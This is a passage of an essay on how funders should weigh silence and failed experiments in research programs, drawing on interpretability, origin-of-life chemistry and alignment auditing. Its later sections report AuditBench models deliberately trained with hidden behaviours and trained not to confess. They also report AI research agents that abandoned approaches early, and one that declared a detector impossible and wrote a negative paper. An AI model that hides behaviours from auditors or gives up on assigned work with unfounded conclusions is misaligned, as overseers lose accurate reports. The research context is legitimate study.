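In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that descriptions of a model using its own neurons can be as sparse as those using an autoencoder's latents. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce that evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model called InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature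 there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer recovers it, and that he knows of no second example. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape that both have.

His best evidence against superposition comes from retraining the image model. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix more of them. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader concepts instead. One neuron might cover all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. He also added newer techniques for helping deep networks learn, and the share of easily understood neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%, with no change in size or training data.

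The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron first responded to "iy", then came to respond to "diy" during training, and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it mixed unrelated things.

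Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on a newer Qwen model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in one part of the model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. A judge that saw only a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, because random text is rarely about the right subject. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced their strong activity with the activity their descriptions predicted. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

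In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. The two subjects seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

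These findings considerably weaken the case for sparse autoencoders. As Shone and Dunlap explain, each neuron multiplies a fixed direction by its activity and adds the result to the model's running activation. An autoencoder tries to construct the same kind of sum, but here the model itself supplies the directions and strengths. Other parts of the model, which move information between words, also add to the activation, and an autoencoder could still be useful for those contributions. But researchers introduced autoencoders partly because they thought the neurons' own contributions were unreadable.

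Some experts are unconvinced. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's, since a researcher could know what most neurons respond to and still not know how millions of them together produce a plan.

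*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption, shared by sparse autoencoders and many other methods, that a direction represents one concept and its strength represents how much of that concept is present. Hewitt trained a single direction that made a model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. The experiment shows that a label for a direction may be wrong at a strength nobody has tested, though not that models normally work this way, because he searched for a direction with this property.

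*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also compares neurons with simpler methods. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This is roughly what one would expect from Marks's reply, since readable parts usually classify less well than trained classifiers, even when those parts are the model's own neurons. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, though, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors.

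### What DeepMind's decision left open

By late 2026 a funder had good reason to stop paying for classifiers made from a few latents, because a simpler method works better wherever labeled examples exist. The case against the autoencoder itself is weaker. It has not produced a reliable list of a model's concepts, but it can still reveal problems that nobody was looking for, and the differences between designs suggest that it could be improved. Small projects to find such problems or improve the designs could be slow rather than failing, but a large program that depends on a complete list of concepts is much harder to defend.

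None of this counts against the aim of reading internal states, because the linear probe that beat the latents also read the model's activations, even if it did not explain them. DeepMind's decision in March 2025 was therefore reasonable as a decision about a technique, and the team was careful to present it that way.

Researchers had to go back and examine neurons to learn that they were more readable than supposed, because the negative results on autoencoders had not shown this. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models account for much of the change since then, so the result may have been fair at the time. But it helped persuade much of the field to study neurons indirectly, much as the lack of any known small polymerase kept RNA researchers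 working on large ones.

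## How far silence and failed experiments should lower confidence

The lack of success with single neurons and small ribozymes was evidence, but in hindsight researchers gave it too much weight. A funder can make the same mistake with *silence*, when a program has not succeeded yet, or with a *negative result*, an experiment or proof showing that something researchers tried does not work. In either case, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which confidence should fall. The drop depends mainly on how likely success would have been if the program were sound.

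### Years without success

Suppose that a program can succeed with probability p, and that if it can, its hazard rate is h. The hazard rate is the chance per year that it succeeds, given that it has not yet done so, and a workable program therefore takes 1/h years on average. After t years without success, the probability that the program can succeed is

p·e^(−ht) / (p·e^(−ht) + 1 − p)

The term e^(−ht) is the share of workable programs that would still be silent after t years. Imagine 100 programs, of which 80 are workable (p = 0.8). If the workable ones take two years on average to succeed (h = 0.5), fewer than one of the 80 will still be silent after ten years. All 20 hopeless programs will be too, so a silent program has about a 3% chance of being workable. But if workable programs take fifty years on average (h = 0.02), about 65 of the 80 will still be silent after ten years, and a silent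 program has about a 77% chance of being workable.

Ten years of silence can therefore lower confidence almost to zero or barely change it, depending on how quickly a sound program would produce results, which nobody knows. Even the best-informed people can misjudge that rate. In 2009 Sutherland expected to make the purine nucleotides next. A funder who started with 80% confidence and took this to mean an average wait of two years would have been down to 3% by 2019, when Carell's group made them in a different way. That figure might have been fair for Sutherland's approach, but it was far too low for the goal of making the nucleotides by any method.

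Past successes are also an unreliable guide to the rate. Tom Davidson, discussing his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, said he had listed some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress. The average milestone still took more than 50 years, and his list left out the many projects that failed. Any such list also leaves out solvable problems that are still unsolved, so a funder who relies on it will set h too high and lose confidence too quickly.

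Economists study the same problem with models called exponential bandits, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, the players divide their effort between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that either pays out at random times or never pays at all. The players might be health authorities testing a new drug, or oil companies exploring a new site. As long as the risky option has paid nothing, confidence in it falls at a rate of

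K × h × p × (1 − p)

where K is the total effort that all the players put into it. A single success raises their confidence to 100%.

Confidence falls fastest when p is near 50% and slowly when p is close to 100%. Two reviewers who agree about h can therefore disagree more after the same period of silence, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. If h is 0.5, a reviewer who began at 99% will be at 89% after five silent years, while one who began at 80% will be at 25%.

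These formulas assume that success is as likely in the first year as in the twelfth. That suits a search in which any experiment might succeed, but not a program that has to complete several steps in order. For such a program, the formulas lower confidence too much early on and too little later. Suppose the program needs five steps, each taking two years on average. After two silent years, a funder who began at 80% confidence should still be at about 80%, because hardly any such program would have finished by then. After twenty silent years, the funder should be at about 10%, while the simple formula with the same ten-year average gives 35%.

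### When the rate itself is uncertain

A funder who does not know h can spread the probability over many possible values. Mathematicians often use a gamma distribution for this, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Silence then makes high rates less believable, because a program with a high rate would probably have finished. If the program can succeed at all, its yearly chance of doing so after t silent years is

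a / (b + t)

With a = 1 and b = 2, the yearly chance starts at 1 in 2 and falls to 1 in 40 after 38 silent years. If the problem is solvable, the chance that the silence lasts another ten years is then 40/50, which leaves a 20% chance of a solution in that time. A funder who was certain that h was 0.5, and who started out 80% confident that the problem was solvable, would put that chance at about 1 in 45 million after the same 38 years, which is absurdly confident for a conclusion based on a guess about the rate.

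The values a = 1 and b = 2 give the same yearly chance as Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), generalizes this rule to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence. The user has to choose the chance of success on the first trial, the date from which to count, what counts as one trial, and a number of "virtual successes". Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that this last number determines how quickly to revise the estimate.

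Davidson objects to Laplace's original rule because it always gives the first trial a 50% chance. Predictions about the early years therefore vary greatly depending on whether a trial is a day, a year or 30 years. After decades of silence, the choice of trial length hardly affects the forecast if the problem is solvable, but it strongly affects whether the problem still looks solvable. The table uses p = 0.8, a = 1 and 38 silent years.

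| b | Chance that the problem is solvable | Chance of success in ten years if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Under 0.1% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 years | 17% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 years | 58% | 15% | 9% |

The 20% figure is therefore easy to misuse. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay about problems such as fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, recommends estimating the chance of success if a solution exists, then multiplying by the chance that one exists. With b = 2, this reduces 20% to about 3%.

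The essay reaches a similar formula by another route. Someone who has no idea of a problem's scale and has spent z units of effort without solving it should give the next unit a chance of α/z, where α is a constant that depends on the kind of problem. In a simpler version, the solver sets a lower and an upper limit on the difficulty and gives every doubling of effort between them the same chance of success. If the limits are 100 and 10,000 person-years, each doubling starts with about a 15% chance. If the first 1,000 person-years fail, the chance for the next 1,000 rises to 30%, but only because the solver assumed that 10,000 person-years would certainly be enough.

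### Counting effort instead of years

Silence counts against a program only if people were working on it. In the model that Keller and colleagues use, confidence falls as the players' total effort grows without a success, so a year of work by ten people counts as much as ten years of work by one. A funder should put person-years of serious effort into the formulas, with h as the chance of success per person-year.

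Calendar years are a poor measure of the effort spent on AI safety because the number of people working on it has changed so much. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time workers in technical AI safety in 2025. If that number had grown by a fifth every year until then, the total effort would be about 3,700 person-years, more than half of it from the last four years. The field is over twenty years old, but few people worked in it for most of that time.

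The same analysis lists MIRI's agent foundations work with ten full-time workers. If ten people had worked on it from 2013 until the team left in 2024, they would have put in roughly 110 person-years. If a workable program of this kind needs 1,000 person-years on average, 110 person-years of silence would lower an initial confidence of 80% only to 78%. If it needs only 50, the same silence would lower that confidence to 31%. The silence is therefore a strong argument against agent foundations only for someone who expected a small team to succeed quickly.

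Estimates of the work done on other programs are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts 50 to 100 full-time workers on sparse autoencoders and related methods. Over two years that would be 100 to 200 person-years, so sparse autoencoders may have received as much work in two years as agent foundations did at MIRI in eleven. The review gives 1 to 10 workers for research on whether an AI system that modifies itself would keep its goals, one of MIRI's old subjects. It has no figure for debate or for agent foundations as a whole, so a funder applying the formula to those programs would have to ask the researchers.

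Not every person-year without a result should lower confidence. For example, the years RNA researchers spent improving large ribozymes were no evidence that small ones did not exist. Ten people who all try the same idea also learn less than ten who try different ones. AI systems now do some research too, so counting only people leaves out a growing part of the effort.

### One failed test

For a negative result, it is easier to work with odds, the probability that an idea is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. To allow for a failed test, multiply the odds by

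chance of failure if the idea is right / chance of failure if the idea is wrong

A test's *power* is the chance that it succeeds if the idea is right. If confidence in an idea starts at 80% and a wrong idea would fail the test 95% of the time, the effect of a failure depends on the power. With 90% power, a right idea fails 10% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the idea is right by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and confidence falls to 30%. With 20% power, a right idea fails 80% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and confidence falls only to 77%. About thirteen independent failures of the weaker test would lower confidence as much as one failure of the stronger test.

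Success on the weak test would be much more informative than failure. It would multiply the odds by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and raise confidence from 80% to 94%. Running an experiment that will probably fail can therefore be sensible, as long as nobody decides beforehand to abandon the idea if the experiment fails.

A search through random molecules can have extremely low power. Gianni and colleagues estimated that a search the size of theirs had only about a 0.1% chance of including a ribozyme of the type they found. If it had found nothing, a chemist who thought it 50% likely that such ribozymes exist should have lowered that estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, though many chemists would probably have given up.

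The same arithmetic applies to silence. If h is 0.02, a year of work is like a test that a workable program passes about 2% of the time and a hopeless one never passes.

Researchers often disagree about a test's power without using the word. After DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, Marks replied that even an ideal autoencoder might not have won. He was saying that the test had low power against the claim that autoencoders find real concepts, though it could still have high power against the narrower claim that they make better classifiers.

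### Many failures with one assumption in common

Thirteen failures of a weak test are strong evidence only if they are independent, and experiments in the same program rarely are. They usually share an assumption, and if it is false, they will all fail.

Suppose a funder thinks a goal has an 80% chance of being reachable and that, if it is, the present route has a 50% chance of leading there. Researchers try ten experiments on this route, each with a 50% chance of success if the route works, and all ten fail. If the goal is reachable, each experiment had a 25% chance of success, so a funder who treated them as ten independent tests of the goal would lower the probability that it is reachable to 18%.

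That estimate is far too low. The first few failures make it likely that the route does not work, so the later ones are to be expected. The correct calculation lowers the chance that the route works from 40% to less than 0.1%, but leaves the chance of reaching the goal at 67%. Further failures on the same route cannot lower that chance below two thirds, because they give the funder no evidence about other routes.

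The same failures should lower confidence in the goal more if the funder had little hope of another route. If the funder had given this route a 90% chance of working, assuming the goal was reachable at all, the failures would lower the probability that the goal is reachable to about 29%. The funder therefore has to judge how much of the original hope depended on the assumption the failed attempts shared. Before 2009, almost every attempt to make nucleotides started from ribose or another finished sugar, so the failures counted heavily against that plan but only moderately against making nucleotides at all.

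AI systems that do research make this mistake too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that set out to build a detector. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The researchers admit that they required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have encouraged this. But the agent also did not use its ability to start again with fresh copies of itself that knew nothing of the failed attempts.

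In *SailSearch* (2026), an AI worker searched for especially hard examples of a problem about networks. It treated a few small failed tests as a reason to drop a whole family of approaches. A human challenged this and asked a second AI system for ideas. That system proposed six approaches based on the design of error-correcting codes, and one of them led to the final set of examples. When the worker later tried to give up again, the second system told it to separate the configurations it had tested from its conclusions about the larger class, which is good advice for human researchers too.

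Different approaches to a problem can also share a difficulty. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who tries several approaches without knowing which are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. Failure might mean the approach is bad, or that the problem is hard and the approach needs more time. As a result, failure on one approach can make another look better.

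Suppose that half of all approaches are sound and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A sound approach takes two years on average if the problem is easy and fifty if it is hard. After researchers spend ten years on a first approach without success, the chance that it is sound falls from 50% to 29%. If they then spend ten years on a second approach and that fails too, the chance that the first is sound rises to 35%. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, which would explain why the first approach had not worked yet even if it is sound.

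Wu proves that the best strategy in this model alternates between new approaches and old ones. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, it would never benefit from returning to an abandoned approach. Origin-of-life chemists returned to an abandoned approach when they revived Orgel's ribose route, though they also had a new idea.

### Whether a solution exists

Origin-of-life researchers know that their largest problem has a solution. Life exists and once did not, so some chemistry must have produced it, on Earth or elsewhere. The claim that such a chemistry exists has a p of 1, so the silence formula gives 1 however long the silence lasts. The seventy-three years since Miller's experiment can lower confidence in a particular route or in finding the answer soon, but not in the existence of an answer.

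This is less comforting to a funder than it sounds. The early Earth had oceans and hundreds of millions of years, while a chemist has some flasks and a few years of funding. If Bains is right that the origin of life may have been an extraordinary fluke, the hazard rate for a laboratory could be tiny even though p is 1. If we again set a = 1 and b = 2, and use calendar years because we have no count of person-years, the chance of success in the next ten years would be about 12%. The existence of life also doesn't guarantee that a particular intermediate goal is possible. For example, life might have begun without RNA, and then there may have been no natural route to RNA before life existed.

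Alignment researchers have no comparable proof. People sometimes act faithfully for others who understand less than they do, as a good doctor does for a patient, but this does not show that developers can train such behavior into a system more capable than any human, or check that they have succeeded. Some alignment goals might be impossible. For example, a complete list of a language model's concepts may not exist, and some correct answers may have no argument that a human could check. For goals like these, p is less than 1, so silence should lower both the estimated chance that the goal can be reached and the expected speed of reaching it.

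Alignment researchers can sometimes prove that something is impossible. Unlike a series of failed experiments, a proof covers every method of the kind it describes, including those nobody has tried. But it applies only to the goal as stated. For example, MIRI's researchers found logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, despite a proof that no program could approximate one earlier way of doing so.

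### When a negative result is informative

A negative result is most informative under these conditions:

1. **A sound idea would probably have passed.** Researchers can check this by first trying the method where they know the right answer, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their artificial data for sparse autoencoders.
2. **A wrong idea would probably have failed.** If wrong ideas fail a test only 20% of the time and right ones 10%, a failure merely halves the odds.
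3. **The researchers can tell which assumption failed.** By also trying a stronger ribozyme, Gianni and colleagues learned that the obstacle to copying QT45 was the pairing of strands. The obfuscated arguments in debate were useful for a similar reason.
4. **The test does not depend on an assumption behind the earlier failures.** After ten failures with finished ribose, an experiment without it will teach chemists more than an eleventh with it.
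5. **Others can see exactly what the researchers tried.** Otherwise they cannot estimate the test's power, which is the difficulty with MIRI's unpublished experiments.

A failed experiment also counts for more when the researchers who ran it hoped it would succeed. They will usually have tried the obvious repairs before reporting a failure, which raises the power of the test. The DeepMind team's negative result on sparse autoencoders therefore deserves more weight than the same result from a critic who made a single attempt.

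## Signs of progress that could be seen before the result

Silence and failed tests mostly lower confidence in a program. A funder renewing a grant also needs some reason to think the work is getting closer to its result, and researchers can usually offer several. They may be able to describe their obstacles more precisely, or their attempts may fail for new reasons. Other groups may reuse their partial results, and rivals may adopt their tools. A metric they track may keep improving, their method may work outside its toy setting, or one of their forecasts may come true.

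The table applies these signs to six programs, each at a date when a funder might have had to decide, using only what people knew then. "Right" means the sign's presence or absence pointed to what happened later. "Too hopeful" and "too gloomy" mean it pointed to a better or worse outcome than the one that followed, and "unclear" means the evidence was sparse or mixed.

| Sign | Nucleotides, 2004 | Self-copying RNA, 2013 | Explaining life's origin, 1974 | Agent foundations, 2016 | Debate, 2020 | Sparse autoencoders, 2024 |
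|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What happened later* | *Two made in 2009* | *Not reached* | *Not reached* | *Not reached when the team left MIRI* | *Repaired in theory, helped in training* | *Lost to a simpler method* |
| Obstacles stated more exactly | Right | Too hopeful | Right | Too hopeful | Right | Right |
| Failures that differ | Right | Right | Unclear | Too hopeful | Right | Unclear |
| Partial results reused by others | Right | Too hopeful | Too hopeful | Right | Unclear | Too hopeful |
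| Rivals adopting the tools | Too gloomy | Unclear | Unclear | Right | Unclear | Too hopeful |
| A rising proxy measure | Unclear | Too hopeful | Too hopeful | Unclear | Unclear | Too hopeful |
| Success outside the toy setting | Too gloomy | Right | Right | Right | Too gloomy | Right |
| Forecasts that came true | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Too hopeful | Unclear | Unclear |

Several of these judgments are open to dispute, and six cases are far too few for statistics. The debate column could still change, since the first full test of the repaired protocol went badly.

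### The signs that misled

Rising proxy measures were the least reliable sign of progress. Three of the programs had a measure that clearly improved, and each time the improvement gave too hopeful a picture. The measures were the length of RNA a ribozyme could copy, the number of life's molecules chemists could make, and how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activations. All three could rise without the program getting much closer to its goal.

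Reuse by others and adoption by rivals were not much better as signs of progress. By 2024 competing AI companies were training sparse autoencoders, which showed that the method was popular but not that it found real concepts. Reuse was better evidence in the nucleotide case, because Sutherland's group used reactions from 1970 and 1971 in a new route and could test whether it made a nucleotide. The choices of rivals were misleading in that case, because many researchers had turned to simpler genetic molecules shortly before the search for nucleotides succeeded.

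None of the six programs had a convincing success outside the toy setting at the chosen date, so this sign was discouraging every time. It has four correct entries, but a funder who predicted failure for every program would have been right just as often.

Forecasts, which Lakatos valued most, could have been the best sign of progress, but the programs recorded hardly any that could be checked. MIRI correctly predicted that its 2016 reviewers would be unimpressed, but this was not evidence of progress, because MIRI expected that reaction whether or not its research was progressing.

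Of the signs considered, exactly stated obstacles matched the outcomes best. They were present in both programs that later advanced and absent from two of the four that did not. The other two were agent foundations and self-copying RNA, for which Szostak had published a list of eight problems in 2012. The number of obstacles may explain why these two did not advance. In 2004 Sutherland's route lacked a source for one ingredient, and in 2020 debate had one kind of argument it could not handle. Szostak's eight problems affected one another, and MIRI's agenda contained several open problems besides the one that logical induction addressed. A funder could reasonably ask how many obstacles remain as well as how clearly the researchers can state them. However, a distinction like this is easy to find once you know how the cases ended.

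### Cases chosen after a success

The nucleotide story is well known because Sutherland's long search succeeded, so it doesn't show that funders should be patient. Suppose that 1,000 groups had each spent twelve years on a difficult search and 20 had succeeded. A historian who studied those 20 would find that all of them had persisted despite doubts, but so had the other 980, and few people would have written about them. To learn how often persistence succeeds, a funder needs to know how many persistent groups failed, and nobody has kept that record for prebiotic chemistry or alignment.

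*Early-career setback and future career impact* describes a screening effect in which early failure drives less determined researchers out of science. Those who remain may then do well on average even if the setback taught them nothing. A group that has worked on a stalled program for ten years has been through similar screening, so its members are probably more determined than most, but their determination is weak evidence that their idea is right.

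### Repeated failure in grants, startups and attacks

A better study would follow everyone who fails, including those who give up. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, did this with three large collections of data:

- 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from 1985 to 2015. An attempt succeeded if the NIH funded it.
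- 58,111 startups backed by venture capital, involving 253,579 people, from 1970 to 2016. A startup succeeded if it went public or another company bought it at a high price within five years of its first investment.
- 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organizations, from 1970 to 2017. Grimly, an attack counted as a success if it killed at least one person.

They counted people and organizations as unsuccessful if they had made no further attempt for at least five years after their last failure.

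Among people who eventually succeeded, the last failed attempt was better than the first, but runs of failure were longer than expected from luck alone. Pure luck would not produce that improvement, and simply learning from each failure would make long runs of failure rarer than under luck.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which an attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. For each part of a new attempt, the applicant either reuses the best version from the last k attempts, which takes no time, or writes a new version, which takes time and gets a random score. The chance of writing a new version is

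p = (1 − b)^α

where b is the score of the best version the applicant still has, and α controls how readily the applicant leaves good work alone. If α is 0.6 and b is 0.9, the applicant still rewrites that part about a quarter of the time, and nine times out of ten the new version is worse. An applicant who draws on only the latest attempt has then lost the good version. An applicant who draws on the last two can go back to it.

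The model therefore has a threshold at k = 1/α, which is about 1.7 in this example. Below it, people stagnate, because they keep losing good versions and starting again. Above it, they keep what works and have less to rewrite each time, so the gaps between attempts shrink. The nth gap, as a fraction of the first, is roughly

Tₙ ≈ n^(−γ)

where γ measures how fast the gaps shrink. It was about 0.35 for the successful grant applicants. If the first gap was 12 months, the second would be about 9 months, the fourth about 7 and the tenth about 5. In the model, a small difference in k can separate two people who start out alike. It is also unnecessary to remember every failure. With α at 0.6, drawing on the last three attempts leads to improvement as fast as drawing on all of them.

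The data broadly fit these predictions. People who later succeeded had failed about as many times in a row as people who gave up. Among those who failed many times, the two groups' first attempts were equally good. But the successful group's second attempts were better than their first, and the time between their failures shrank, while the unsuccessful group showed neither change. The difference in timing was visible from the second failure, although for terrorist attacks it was weak at that point and could have been chance (p = 0.09). In the model in Yin and colleagues' preprint, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, people who stagnate work at least as much as those who progress, and they make more changes, many of them to parts that were already good.

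A simple statistical model that used only the timing of an applicant's first three failures could rank a random eventual winner above a random eventual loser almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive for a prediction that ignores the content of the application, but a funder who relied on it alone would make many mistakes. The shrinking gaps may also partly reflect other advantages, since an applicant who gets encouraging comments or has a large laboratory can resubmit sooner and is more likely to succeed anyway.

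### Whether the finding applies to research programs

A research program is harder to judge in this way because it rarely consists of similar attempts that each clearly succeed or fail. The time between milestones is a poor substitute. In the main line of RNA-copying ribozymes, the first two gaps between new versions averaged nine years and the next five averaged less than three, yet no ribozyme from that line has copied itself. In the nucleotide work, anyone judging by the gaps would have given up during the 32 years between the 1971 and 2003 steps.

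The model also leaves out competition and learning from other people's failures, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. In research, learning from others often matters most. Sutherland's synthesis, for example, depended on old reactions discovered by other chemists.

The finding is more useful inside a program, where researchers do repeat similar experiments. A funder could ask for a short record of what the researchers kept from each of their last several attempts and what they changed. The researchers who ran the physics debates, for example, kept the basic game and changed one rule after another. A group that starts every attempt from scratch may be stagnating, even if it is working hard.

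### Alignment auditing as a "numbers-go-up" science

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field should adopt a shared metric for progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) contrasts alignment with neural network design, where researchers know they are making progress if a new design predicts text better for the same amount of computing. Alignment researchers have no such measure, so they argue about whether debate or interpretability is promising and rely on the opinions of a few prominent people.

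Marks proposed a way to measure progress in *alignment auditing*, the part of the field that investigates AI systems for hidden or unwanted behavior. Researchers would train models with known hidden flaws, have an AI agent look for the flaws, and count a new tool as progress if it helps the agent find more of them. Marks noted that only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits existed at the time, and that building it had taken 8 to 12 person-months. Researchers would also have to keep updating the tests as AI systems changed. Tools tested only on planted flaws might not work on any others, so Marks wanted to add flaws that had arisen by accident, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

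Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed. He thinks that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they send people in the wrong direction. The greater a scientific advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. Predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would explain was about as hard as inventing the theory. Ngo also thinks it is healthy for new researchers to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing. In his view, their job is to understand the problem rather than improve a score somebody else designed.

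Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm but said Ngo had not shown that this one was bad. Ryan Greenblatt, who supported the proposal, came closer to showing it. His largest concern was that the test models might be too unlike the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so just questioning them works well, but he does not expect questioning to work on the systems that worry him most.

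In February 2026 Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, tried a larger version of the idea in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a second AI system wrote varied text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. A tool meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the models confessed to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

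These results give each side some support. Several tools that had looked good when researchers tested them separately did not help the agent, and researchers might not have noticed this without a shared benchmark. But the scores depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest kind of model, the best tool found 86.6% of the behaviors, compared with 40.2% for ordinary conversation. On the hardest kind, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse. If researchers had agreed to test on the easy models, they would have been confidently improving tools that fail on the hard ones.

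In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers, to look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's judgments. They measured the fraction of the performance gap closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five. But when the team tried another of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not adapted the method well enough.

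In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). Each agent had to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. For all ten behaviors, the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is the strongest evidence so far that improving a score can produce real improvements. The models were small, though, and researchers already knew how to measure all ten behaviors, whereas Ngo's objection is strongest when researchers don't know how to measure the problem.

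### The drift toward easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, says he thinks the field's incentives are wrong even without official metrics. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months working on how to get an AI system to report what it really knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate. He produces some small results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

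Wentworth adds that people turn away from hard problems of their own accord. They reach the difficult part, see no way to start, and go back to something easier. Afterwards they justify the switch, for example by saying that the easier version will still help a little. He would recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience can see ways to begin.

The selection argument is plausible, and most of the signs in the table would make the problem worse because they favor Bob, who has reusable results and rising numbers, over Alice, who has neither. But Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems, and says he is not trying to persuade those who disagree. Debate also fits Bob's story badly, because its researchers ran into a serious obstacle in 2020, published it, and made it the target of later work. A precisely stated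 obstacle is also the only sign that would count in Alice's favor. If she wrote down why her problem is hard before leaving, a funder could count that as a result, and the next person would not have to start from nothing.

Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, is more optimistic for a related reason. Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time but still thought the field was advancing, because science usually progresses through ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's system, for example, did not at first predict the planets' positions better than the old one. Computer scientists have learned more by studying why some problems are hard than by waiting for clean solutions. Shimi takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimi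 wants many different approaches because nobody can find every clue alone.

Funders have to judge a research direction before people usually learn whether it was right. Shimi's examples are all mistakes that led somewhere, and he also recommends studying the most successful startups and explaining why their early ideas were better than they looked. The same exercise on failed startups would produce many equally good explanations. Still, some mistakes are visibly productive at the time because the next researcher can learn from them what to change. The short essay *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* similarly suggests asking whether a line of work is likely to lead to better ones, as well as whether it is making progress on its own problems.

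### When the object of study changes

Old results in chemistry keep their value because molecules do not change, though better instruments may show chemists more about them. Ribose behaves as it did in 1970, so chemists could return to Orgel's route more than forty years later and repair its worst step. AI systems, by contrast, change every few months, so an alignment result can stop applying, and an idea that was impossible to test can become testable without anyone having worked on it.

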